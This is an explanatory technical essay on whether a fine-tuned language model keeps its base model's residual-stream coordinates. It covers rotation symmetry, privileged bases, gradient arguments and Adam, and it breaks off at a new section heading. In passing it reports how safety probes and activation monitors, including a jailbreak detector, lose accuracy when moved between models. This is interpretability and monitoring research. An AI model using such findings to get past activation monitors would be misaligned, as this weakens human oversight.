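# The residual stream as a shared coordinate system: comparing a fine-tuned model with its base position by position

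## The residual stream, fine-tuning and what can be paired

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it computes the prediction, it keeps a long vector of numbers for each piece of the text, and each layer adds to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and many of their tools for studying language models read it.

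After a model's first, long training run, developers usually fine-tune it before release, which means they continue training from the existing weights so that it follows instructions, reasons at greater length or refuses certain requests. Researchers can compare the residual streams of the original and fine-tuned models to learn what the extra training changed. They may also want to use a tool built for reading the original model on the fine-tuned one. Both uses assume that the numbers in the fine-tuned model's residual stream still mean what they meant in the original.

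### From a token to a prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary entry, and the row for the token at position j becomes the starting value of the stream at that position. The vector h(l, j) denotes the stream at position j after layer l, so h(0, j) is the starting value. Each vector has d entries, where d is the model's width. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 vectors, one after each layer at each position, or about 13 million numbers. An activation is one of these vectors, the value of the stream at one layer and one position for one input.

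Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic. In modern models, each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so the normalisation doesn't change the stream itself. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and offset to each coordinate. Llama 2 and many models since use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

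The attention block moves information between positions. For position j it computes a weight for every position up to and including j, takes a weighted sum of linear projections of the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at j. The feed-forward block handles one position at a time: it multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to width d, and adds that too. With m for the value halfway through the layer:

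m(l, j) = h(l−1, j) + Attention(Norm h(l−1, 1), …, Norm h(l−1, j))

h(l, j) = m(l, j) + FeedForward(Norm m(l, j))

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the token at position j+1.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describing the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its value is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have written, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. This additive structure is one reason to compare two models by subtraction. If h′ denotes the fine-tuned model's activation, then h′(l, j) − h(l, j) is exactly the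 difference between the two embeddings plus the differences between what corresponding blocks wrote. This holds for any two models with the same dimensions, even if the result isn't meaningful.

The residual stream can be called a shared coordinate system in two senses. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes it as a common coordinate system for the parts of a single model, because every attention head and neuron writes into the same space. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out a limit to this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which is that a middle layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the final layer uses. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base relies on the other sense, and requires layer 10 of one model to use the same directions as layer 10 of the other, even if layer 30 uses different ones.

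### Pairing by position

The restriction to positions up to j, known as the causal mask, makes the comparison clean. The starting vector h(0, j) depends only on the token at j, and each later layer computes its value at j from the previous layer's values at positions 1 to j. So at every depth, h(l, j) depends only on the tokens up to j.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) put the same system prompt before every user message, so a given model's activations before the message are identical whatever the user asks. They discard those positions when studying how the model represents a particular word in the message, but keep them when studying what fine-tuning changed, because any difference between the two models there can't come from the choice of user prompt.

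When a base model and its fine-tuned version process the same token sequence, each produces one vector at every layer and position. Apart from rounding, any difference between the two vectors at a given layer and position comes from the weights. A modest amount of text gives many of these pairs without any labeling. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of pretraining text.

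The token sequences have to match. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, feeds prompts in as raw text, with no chat formatting or start token, so that a base model and its successors process exactly the same tokens. A different chat template would break the match even if the user had typed the same words.

Letting each model write its own answer breaks the pairing too. If both models get the same question and one begins its reply with "The" while the other begins with "Let", the pairs are intact only up to the end of the question. From the first differing token on, the text up to position j differs between the models, so a difference between their activations there mixes the change in the model with the change in the text. Running both models over the same finished transcript, whichever model wrote it, avoids this, but at least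 one of them may then be processing text it would have been unlikely to produce.

Two models' positions can also be paired even if the models don't share coordinates. *NinaXander* (2026) describes an attempt to join two language models from different architecture families. Both have 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, and the training examples come from feeding both the same token sequence, so their positions correspond. But the first model's vectors still have to be converted to the second model's coordinate system before the second model can use them.

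### What counts as fine-tuning

The word covers two separate choices: which weights are free to move, and what the training rewards.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction, called an adapter. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses a rank of 16. At that rank, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Engineers can keep the adapter separate while the model runs, or merge it beforehand by adding BA to W. A variant called QLoRA trains the adapter on a base model whose weights are stored in 4 bits each.

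As for the training signal, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example responses token by token. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own responses, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Distillation, in the sense that matters here, is supervised fine-tuning on text from a stronger model: the distilled models in Tsatsos's study came from about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek curated with its reasoning model R1. (People also use the word for training a fresh network to imitate a larger one. Such a network has no base model in the relevant sense, because it doesn't start from anyone's weights.)

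These methods vary enormously in how much extra training they involve. Blasi Núñez and colleagues test two relatives of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. One had a single pass of LoRA training on a small preference dataset to make its tone more conversational. The other was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens of code-heavy text and then went through a new round of instruction tuning. A result from the first kind of fine-tuned model may not hold for the second. The base model is whichever model the extra training started from, so it may already be a chat model, as both of Duan's are.

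Fine-tuning methods that allow a direct comparison preserve the architecture. The two models need the same width, or their vectors have different lengths; the same number and order of layers, or layer 12 has no counterpart; and the same tokenizer, or position 40 in one model isn't position 40 in the other. LoRA preserves the architecture because BA has the same shape as the matrix it corrects. Removing layers to make a model cheaper to run changes the architecture, even if everything else stays nearly the same.

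### The tools that read an activation

A reader, in what follows, is any tool that takes an activation and reports something about it. The main kinds are these:

- The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing, and returns a ranked list of tokens.
- The tuned lens first passes the activation through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), one per layer, which researchers train to match the model's final output.
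- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a matrix that records how a small change at layer l moves the final layer's vectors, averaged over ordinary text.
- Patchscope inserts the activation into the model while it processes an unrelated prompt and records which token the model then predicts.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds it as a sum of the few learned directions, called features, whose coefficients are not.
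- A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from the activation h, with w and b fitted on labelled examples, to predict a property such as whether a request is harmful.
- An activation verbalizer is a language model that researchers have trained to describe an activation in ordinary words.

Two verbalizers come up repeatedly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a verbalizer trained with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the verbalizer's description. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is accurate. The verbalizer in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answers questions about activations, or differences between activations, that researchers inject into it.

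Fitting a reader takes labelled data, computing time or both, so people want to reuse the one they have. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new verbalizer for a fine-tuned model would cost an auditor more than the audit itself. The paper's experiments apply the original verbalizer to the fine-tuned model unchanged. Reusing a reader unchanged is not normal practice across model families. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a system that reads Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models, but it needs an adapter trained for each one.

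### Three strengths of the assumption

Researchers usually state the assumption in terms of the task at hand. Tsatsos, for example, requires a successor to preserve the base model's representation of harmfulness closely enough for a fixed linear classifier to keep working. Versions that don't depend on the task are also useful, and there are three, each much stronger than the one before.

The weakest is that the two models' vectors have equal dimensions, which follows from preserving the architecture. This makes subtraction possible but does not by itself make the result informative, since one can rotate a model's entire residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get identical behaviour.

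The next is that some affine map relates the two sets of activations. For a given layer there is a d by d matrix M and a vector c such that

h′ = Mh + c + e

where h and h′ are paired activations from the base and the fine-tuned model, and the error e is small across inputs. If M is invertible, nothing that a linear tool could find in h has gone missing from h′, apart from whatever the error obscures. It may just sit along different directions. A good fit is only evidence for this on pairs that played no part in the fitting. At width 4,096 the matrix has 16.8 million free entries, and with 4,097 pairs or fewer an affine map will generally fit perfectly even if the two models have nothing to do with each other.

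The strongest version adds that M is close to the identity matrix and c is small. The two models then share coordinates, meaning that a direction in the base model carries the same information in the fine-tuned model without conversion.

Subtraction needs the strongest version. Substituting the formula into the difference gives

h′ − h = (M − I)h + c + e

where I is the identity matrix. If M equals I, what remains is a constant shift plus whatever training changed for this particular input. If it doesn't, the first term grows with the activation itself and can swamp the rest. Take a toy model of width two with h = (3, 1). If training adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, the difference is (0, 0.5), which is exactly what training added. If the fine-tuned model has merely swapped its two coordinates, the difference is (−2, 2), a large vector that reflects no new information at all. Milder changes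 matter as well. A rotation that turns every vector by 10 degrees leaves a difference about 17% as long as the activation, and a light fine-tune may well have added less than that.

A linear probe requires less agreement between the two models. Leaving out the error, its score on the fine-tuned model becomes w·(Mh + c) + b, so M only has to keep w·Mh close to w·h. If M moves an activation at right angles to w, the score doesn't change, however large the move. The shift c adds the same amount, w·c, to every score, which preserves the ranking of inputs but can put a fixed alarm threshold in the wrong place. An SAE requires more agreement because it has thousands of directions, and each must stay roughly where it was. Natural language autoencoders rescale every activation to a fixed length before processing it, so they could not detect a fine-tune that only made the vectors longer. The logit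 lens requires no agreement between the two models when it is applied to the fine-tuned model with that model's own unembedding.

When only the middle version holds, a reader trained on the base model may still be usable if the updated model's activations are first mapped back to the base model's. Duan fits such a map using paired activations without labels, then applies the original probe to the mapped vectors. This method suits a probe better than it suits subtraction, because a fitted affine map will remove a constant shift as readily as it undoes a rotation, and that shift may be what fine-tuning added.

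## Why equal dimensions do not give two models the same coordinates

Equal dimensions don't guarantee shared coordinates, because one can rotate a model's residual stream and adjust its weights so that its outputs stay the same. A transformer's blocks write to the stream through one set of matrices and read from it through another, so the reading matrices can undo the rotation applied to the writing matrices.

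### Rotating the stream

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a d by d matrix whose inverse is its transpose Qᵀ. Multiplying vectors by Q preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so Q is a rotation (possibly combined with a reflection, which makes no difference here). Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm by any such Q without changing its predictions. They use this to compress models, choosing rotations that pack most of the stream's variation into the first coordinates and then deleting the last ones.

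The proof goes through the model in order. We assume for now that the normaliser only divides by the root mean square and has no learned gains.

1. **Embedding.** Replace the starting vector of every vocabulary entry by Q times that vector. The stream then starts at Qh(0, j) instead of h(0, j).
2. **Normalisation.** The root mean square of a vector depends only on its length and its number of entries, and Q changes neither. So Norm(Qh) = Q Norm(h).
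3. **Attention.** Replace each query, key and value matrix W by WQᵀ. Since WQᵀQ Norm(h) = W Norm(h), the queries, keys and values are the same numbers as before, and so are the attention weights. Replace the output matrix O, which writes to the stream, by QO. The block now adds Q times what it used to add.
4. **Feed-forward block.** Multiply the first matrix by Qᵀ on the right, so that the nonlinear function receives the same inputs as before. Multiply the last matrix, and any bias that follows it, by Q on the left.
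5. **Unembedding.** Each token's score is a dot product u·Norm(h), where u is that token's column of the unembedding matrix. Replace u by Qu. A dot product doesn't change when both vectors rotate together, so every score stays the same.

Addition preserves the rotation, because Qh + Qa = Q(h + a). The rotated model therefore has h′(l, j) = Qh(l, j) at every layer and position. Its attention weights and feed-forward neuron activations are identical to the original's, so comparing only those would show no difference between the models.

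The same Q has to apply to the whole stream, because each layer passes the old vector along and adds to it. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the important directions differed from block to block. To give each block its own rotation, they had to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past the block, and a standard transformer has no such matrix.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding matters little. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The rotation raised the model's test loss of about 3.02 nats by far less than the usual variation between random seeds. Rotated checkpoints also exist outside such experiments, because engineers sometimes rotate a model before storing its weights at low precision.

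Without the normaliser, any invertible matrix could replace Q, because the matrices that read from the stream could undo a stretch as easily as a rotation. The normaliser rules this out because a stretch changes different vectors' lengths by different factors. Doubling the first coordinate takes (3, 4) from length 5 to 7.2 and (4, 3) from length 5 to 8.5, and no fixed later matrix can correct for both. *DotResize* (2025), which compresses models by merging neurons, handles general invertible maps by factoring out an orthogonal part for RMSNorm. Multiplying the entire stream by one constant barely changes the outputs, since the normaliser divides the constant out, apart from the effect of the tiny number that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. So two models with the same outputs can also have activations of different lengths.

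### An example with two coordinates

Take a model of width two with h = (3, 4), and a block that reads only the first coordinate. Its reading vector is w = (1, 0), and it gets w·h = 3. A 90-degree rotation sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The activation becomes h′ = (−4, 3), the reading vector becomes w′ = (0, 1), and w′·h′ is again 3. (The normaliser would divide both activations by 3.54, so it can be left out.)

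Suppose the block adds (1, −2) to the stream, giving (4, 2). The rotated block adds (2, 1), giving (−2, 4), which is (4, 2) after the rotation. The same rotation relates the two models' streams after any number of layers.

The difference between the two activations, h′ − h = (−7, −1), has length 7.07, while h itself has length 5, even though the two models do exactly the same thing. A probe with weights w, built on the first model, would output −4 on the second model instead of 3.

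A random rotation at width 4,096 turns h almost exactly at right angles to its original direction, so the difference between the rotated and original vectors is again about 1.41 times as long as h.

### Gains, mean subtraction and shared matrices

Real transformers have some parts that do refer to individual coordinates. How much these restrict the rotation depends on the part.

RMSNorm's learned gains don't exclude any rotation. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the next matrix W computes WD Norm(h). One can replace W by WD, set every gain to 1, and then rotate as before. The resulting model still has the same architecture.

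The gains matter if they are left in the normalisers. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the normaliser has to commute with the change of coordinates, and no two coordinates have the same gains in every normaliser, the only orthogonal matrices that qualify are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip their signs. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public checkpoints and found no two coordinates with the same gains in every normaliser.

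LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes a vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, and move the scales into the reading matrices. The result is a model with RMSNorm, which they can rotate freely. If the LayerNorm operation has to stay, Q must map (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or to its opposite, but it can still rotate the other d − 1 dimensions (4,095 at width 4,096) in any way. Every reading matrix comes after a LayerNorm, so adding the same number to all coordinates of an activation does not change the output. The activations of two LayerNorm models could therefore differ by any amount in this direction, and that difference would appear when one is subtracted from the other.

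**Tied embeddings.** Some models use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. Tying alone is compatible with rotation, because the steps above multiply both e and u by Q. However, the gains D of the final normaliser restrict which rotations are possible. Moving them into the unembedding would make it different from the embedding and break the tie. If they stay separate, the score for a token with vector e is e·D Norm(h). After rotation, with new gains D′, it is e·QᵀD′Q Norm(h). The two scores agree for all tokens only if QᵀD′Q = D. When the final gains are all different, this again leaves only signed permutations, with D′ holding the old gains in their new order. Untying the two matrices removes the restriction but requires storing a second matrix.

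**Normalised outputs.** In some architectures, each block also normalises its output, with gains, before adding it to the stream. These gains come after the block's last matrix, so no later matrix can absorb them. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the old gains. To add Q times the old output, the block would need a new diagonal gain matrix D′ and a rotation R of the vector before normalisation such that D′R = QD. Multiplying each side by its own transpose gives D′² = QD²Qᵀ, so QD²Qᵀ has to be diagonal. If the gains all differ in size, Q must again be a signed permutation.

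Even the most restricted of these cases allows the coordinates to be in any order. Sweeney randomly reordered the coordinates of seven models, also flipping signs at random where the architecture allows it, and no output score changed by more than about 0.0001. When Sweeney flipped signs in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm doesn't allow it, the error was 105.8.

A tool that depends on a model's coordinates stops working properly when those coordinates are relabelled. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the adapter reached 94.5% accuracy. On a relabelled copy of the base model, the same adapter reached 62.2%, compared with 52.5% for the copy without an adapter. Relabelling the adapter in the same way brought accuracy back to 94.4%. The original adapter lost most of its benefit on the copy even though the two base models have the same width,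 architecture and outputs.

### What equal outputs do determine

A rotated copy is a special case because it is made from the original. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ask how the final activations of two models must be related if the models produce the same outputs, whatever their weights and internal design.

Let z be the vector that the first model multiplies by its readout matrix R to get the scores for all tokens, and let z* and R* be the same for the second model. Both vectors have d entries. If the two models give equal scores, then R*z* = Rz for every input. Suppose that the vectors z span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d, which is easy to satisfy when the vocabulary is much larger than d. Then R* has a left inverse L, so z* = LRz. The single matrix A = LR therefore converts every final vector of the first model into the corresponding vector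 of the second. The same argument with the models swapped shows that A is invertible. If the readout includes a bias for each token, the conversion can also include a constant shift.

Equal outputs guarantee the middle of the three versions of the assumption exactly at the final layer, but they don't help establish the strongest. They are compatible with every invertible A, because a model with final vectors Az and readout matrix RA⁻¹ gives the same scores as the original. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate form of the result, in which nearly equal outputs imply that some linear map nearly relates the final vectors. The error depends on how well-conditioned the readout matrix is. This form is the relevant one for fine-tuning, which is supposed to change the outputs.

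The theorem covers only the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries. Two models could reach the same scores through different intermediate steps, and then there might be no affine map between their middle layers. This is a serious gap in practice because many comparisons of base and fine-tuned models use a middle layer.

Lee and Kondor take the result as a reason to use linear probes, since an affine change of coordinates turns each linear probe into another with the same scores. Probes tied to particular coordinates don't have this property. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor fitted one probe that could use all products of pairs of coordinates and another that could use only 50 selected terms. After random affine changes of coordinates, they could convert the full probe exactly. The restricted probe had to keep the terms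 selected in the old coordinates, and it did far worse than predicting the average.

### Why trained models still favour some coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This would be surprising if the choice of coordinates made no difference during training either, because each feature should then point in a more or less random direction, spread thinly over thousands of coordinates. Interpretability researchers call a set of coordinates privileged when a model's features line up with it more than chance would explain.

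Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in the 200-million-parameter model, which has a width of 1,280. Over a test batch of 128 sequences, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. As a general test, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

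LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails in the activations, since it treats coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a normaliser that has a single gain for all coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean. These models performed as well as those with LayerNorm, and the tails of their activations were, if anything, heavier.

The second possible cause was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes and so might favor keeping large features in their own coordinates. Rotating a finished model has a negligible effect, which already counts against this explanation, but precision might still matter during training. So Elhage and colleagues trained two further models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. All blocks in the first model used the same rotation, while every read and every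 write in the second had its own. Both reached essentially the same loss as an ordinary model, so a transformer evidently doesn't need privileged coordinates. The kurtosis of the stream itself was close to 3 in both models. When the rotation was shared, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates where the blocks computed, but they almost vanished when the rotations were separate.

That left Adam, the standard optimiser for training these models, as the remaining explanation. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Because it does this one weight at a time, it treats the axes in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues accept this explanation only provisionally, since they reached it by elimination. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*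 follows their suggestion to compare Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, rotating a network, training it and rotating it back gives the same result as training it unrotated.

Privileged coordinates do not solve the problem of comparing two models. Adam treats the axes differently from other directions, but it treats all the axes alike. Sweeney points out that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect its arithmetic. So if a model develops a large outlier in coordinate 40, an identical training run from a relabelled starting point would develop it in coordinate 912, say, and perhaps with the opposite sign. The coordinates within one trained model aren't interchangeable, because one may carry an outlier while its neighbour doesn't, but nothing in the architecture or the optimiser determines which one carries it.

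### Separately trained models

Sweeney compares Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately but both have a width of 1,536. The comparison uses R² on held-out activations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average. Using one model's activations unchanged to predict the other's gives an R² of −0.971. Two unrelated sets of centred vectors with the same spread would give −1, so the two models' raw coordinates match little better than unrelated ones would.

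Relabelling the coordinates hardly helps, with the best fit still giving an R² below −0.7. The best rotation reaches an R² of 0.146, and a regularised linear map reaches 0.467. Some information in the two streams therefore corresponds linearly, but even the linear map leaves over half of the variance unexplained. Sweeney also searched for individual coordinates with a stable counterpart in the other model, requiring the same partner and the same sign on four different sets of text, and found only 15 out of 1,536.

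In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the random seed, Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter models on the same text from different starting weights, then interpolated between their weights. The loss rose as much as 1.68 nats above a straight line between the two models' own losses. Matching coordinates and signs before interpolating reduced this peak to 0.42 nats, so relabelling accounted for much of the mismatch in these models.

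Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested how much an affine map can recover when the two models come from the same family but differ in size. Their method, stitching, runs the first layers of one model, converts the residual stream with the map, and lets the other model finish the computation. For each pair they trained one map from the smaller model to the larger and one back. The training minimised the squared error between converted and actual activations on ordinary web text, plus a penalty for failing to return to the starting point after a round trip. The losses, in nats per token, were as follows:

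| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. This is fair for the GPT-2 pair, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one works about as well as using the small model throughout. It is less accurate for the Gemma pair, where the stitched model is worse than either model alone. The loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28 nats, which is like choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens instead of 11.

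Some tools work better than others after conversion. A linear probe trained on the smaller Pythia model, applied to converted activations from the larger one, was about as accurate on average as a probe trained on the larger model directly. Sparse autoencoders transferred less well. One moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left between 21% and 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because an autoencoder from a narrower model can cover only part of a wider model's space. A converted autoencoder can still speed up training. For the Pythia pair, reaching a high level of explained variance took 30% to 50% less computing when training started from the converted autoencoder instead of from scratch.

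Chen and colleagues also tried to make Gemma answer in other languages by converting steering vectors, which are directions added to the stream to change a model's behaviour. For some languages the converted vector worked about as well as one made for the target model, and for others it hardly worked at all. Autoencoder features that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, tended to convert reliably, while those that respond to its subject matter tended to convert either very well or very badly.

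All of these pairs share a tokenizer and training data, which should make conversion easier. Lee and Kondor moved safety probes between model families, from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. They fitted a linear map on unlabeled paired activations and restricted it to the directions used by a set of 11 probes. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The sentiment probe scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral. The probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

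## Why fine-tuning keeps the base model's coordinates

A fine-tuned model usually shares its base model's coordinates, mainly because it starts from the base model's weights. Training also doesn't systematically push the residual stream to rotate, and most fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. These reasons don't guarantee shared coordinates, but they explain why researchers can often skip the translation needed for separately trained models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which started from unrelated random weights.

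### Starting from the base weights

Before the first update, the fine-tuned model is identical to the base model. In the formula h′ = Mh + c + e, M is the identity and c and e are zero at every layer and position. LoRA has the same starting point, because engineers normally initialize B to zero, which makes BA zero. Any later mismatch between the two models must therefore come from the updates.

A fine-tuned model also inherits the choices that the architecture leaves open, such as which coordinate carries a large outlier. When fine-tuning starts, the outlier is where pretraining put it, and all the later layers are already adapted to its being there.

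Starting from the base model's weights isn't enough to keep its coordinates. That also depends on how far the updates move the weights and in which directions. Every pretrained model also grew out of its own random initialisation, but nobody would expect a probe fitted at initialisation to work on the finished model.

### The gradient has no component along a rotation

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model and Qθ for those of its copy rotated by Q. The two have the same outputs, so any loss that depends only on the outputs satisfies L(Qθ) = L(θ). Now let the rotation grow gradually from nothing, as Q(t) = exp(tA), where A is any matrix with Aᵀ = −A. For every t,

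L(Q(t)θ) = L(θ)

and differentiating at t = 0 gives

∇L(θ) · Aθ = 0

Here Aθ is the direction in which the weights start to move under the rotation generated by A. Its entries are AO for each matrix O that writes to the stream and −WA for each matrix W that reads from it. The gradient is perpendicular to this direction for every A, so a small step of gradient descent has no component that rotates the stream as a whole.

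*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this right angle for any smooth change of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for groups of matrices, including rotations. The result doesn't depend on the data. Kunin and colleagues point out that it holds for every batch separately, so the noise from random batches has no component in these directions either.

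Many reinforcement learning setups add a KL penalty to the loss, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from a reference model's. This penalty limits changes in behaviour, but it doesn't hold the coordinates in place either, because a rotated copy of the reference model has the same probabilities and so a penalty of zero. Ordinary weight decay also favours no particular coordinates, since it only shrinks the weights.

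Suppose a model has a residual stream of width two. One block writes o = (1, 1) to the stream, and a later block reads it with w = (2, 1), which gives w·o = 3. If a larger product would reduce the loss, gradient descent adds a multiple of o to w and the same multiple of w to o. With a multiple of 0.1, w becomes (2.1, 1.1), o becomes (1.2, 1.1), and their product rises to 3.73.

The vector w has turned 1.1 degrees anticlockwise and o has turned 2.5 degrees clockwise, whereas a rotation of the stream would have turned both the same way. If each turn is multiplied by the squared length of its vector (5 for w and 2 for o), the two cancel exactly in the limit of small steps. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a cancellation of angular momenta between layers. So gradient descent routinely turns individual weight vectors without rotating them all together.

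If layer 5 starts to write a concept along a new direction, later blocks that use the concept still read the old one, so the loss will usually rise unless those blocks change too. The gradient therefore tends to oppose moving one concept on its own. It also has no component towards a fully coordinated move, in which every block changes to match, because that move leaves the loss unchanged.

In some architectures, rotating the residual stream would raise the loss even if the weights that read from and write to it were rotated to match. For example, in a model with tied embeddings and a different final gain for each coordinate, only relabelling the coordinates preserves the outputs. No gradual path of equivalent models connects one relabelling to another, so it is hard for small updates to move the model between them.

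### Where this argument stops

The right angle constrains only the direction of each step. For some other symmetries, Kunin and colleagues prove that a quantity stays constant throughout training with infinitely small steps. For instance, if scaling a group of weights doesn't affect the loss, the length of that group stays the same. The corresponding quantity for a rotation, θ·Aθ, is zero for all weights, so the fact that it stays constant doesn't constrain where training ends. Zhao and colleagues report the same problem for rotations. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives conservation laws for parts of transformers, such as an attention layer, but a law about weights inside a layer would not by itself fix the coordinates of the stream.

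A path can in fact be at right angles to the rotations all the way along and still end up rotated. A falling cat does something similar when it turns over in mid-air with no net spin, by bending and twisting in the right order. The same trick works with two weight vectors of equal length:

1. Increase the angle between them by 90 degrees. The lengths are equal, so each vector turns by 45 degrees, in opposite directions.
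2. Lengthen one vector until its squared length is three times the other's.
3. Close the angle by 90 degrees again. The longer vector now turns back by only 22.5 degrees, and the shorter one by 67.5.
4. Shrink the long vector to its original length.

The vectors have the same lengths and the same angle between them as at the start, but both have turned by 22.5 degrees in the same direction. A single fixed loss can't produce the full loop, because gradient descent would have to return to a loss it has already improved on. Several rounds of training on different data could, and part of a loop can also leave some rotation. For small excursions, the leftover rotation is proportional to the area the path encloses, so halving the excursion cuts the rotation to a quarter, which is one reason the size of the updates matters.

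Real training also takes finite steps. After one small step of plain gradient descent, no rotation of the old weights would bring them closer to the new ones. Over many steps this may not hold, because each gradient is at right angles to the rotations only at the point where it is computed. Momentum adds gradients from earlier points, and rounding errors break the symmetry. Batch noise preserves it at each step but makes the path wander. Kunin and colleagues show how finite steps undo the conservation of length in the scaling case. A straight step at right angles to a radius lands slightly outside the circle, so the weights grow. Their equations for this effect closely matched the lengths they measured in VGG-16, an image classifier.

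Adam is the more serious problem, since developers usually fine-tune with it or a close variant. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which destroys the right angle. In the example with w = (2, 1) and o = (1, 1), Adam's first step moves all four entries by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, w turns by 1.1 degrees as before, but o becomes (1.1, 1.1) and doesn't turn, so nothing cancels the turn in w.

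*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests this sensitivity inside attention heads. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations at the start. Under plain gradient descent, they kept computing the same function, apart from numerical noise. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two models that started with a tiny random difference. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. The matrices of a LoRA adapter can be rotated in the same way, because BA doesn't change when B becomes BQ and A becomes QᵀA. Singh finds that Adam breaks this symmetry at the first step too.

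These rotations act inside a head or an adapter and don't affect the residual stream. The experiments show that Adam's path depends on the coordinates it starts in, but not how far Adam would turn the stream during a fine-tune. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) finds that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameter space. If a base model has already settled into coordinates that suit Adam, more training with Adam might tend to leave it there, but that is a guess.

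### How a weight change reaches the stream

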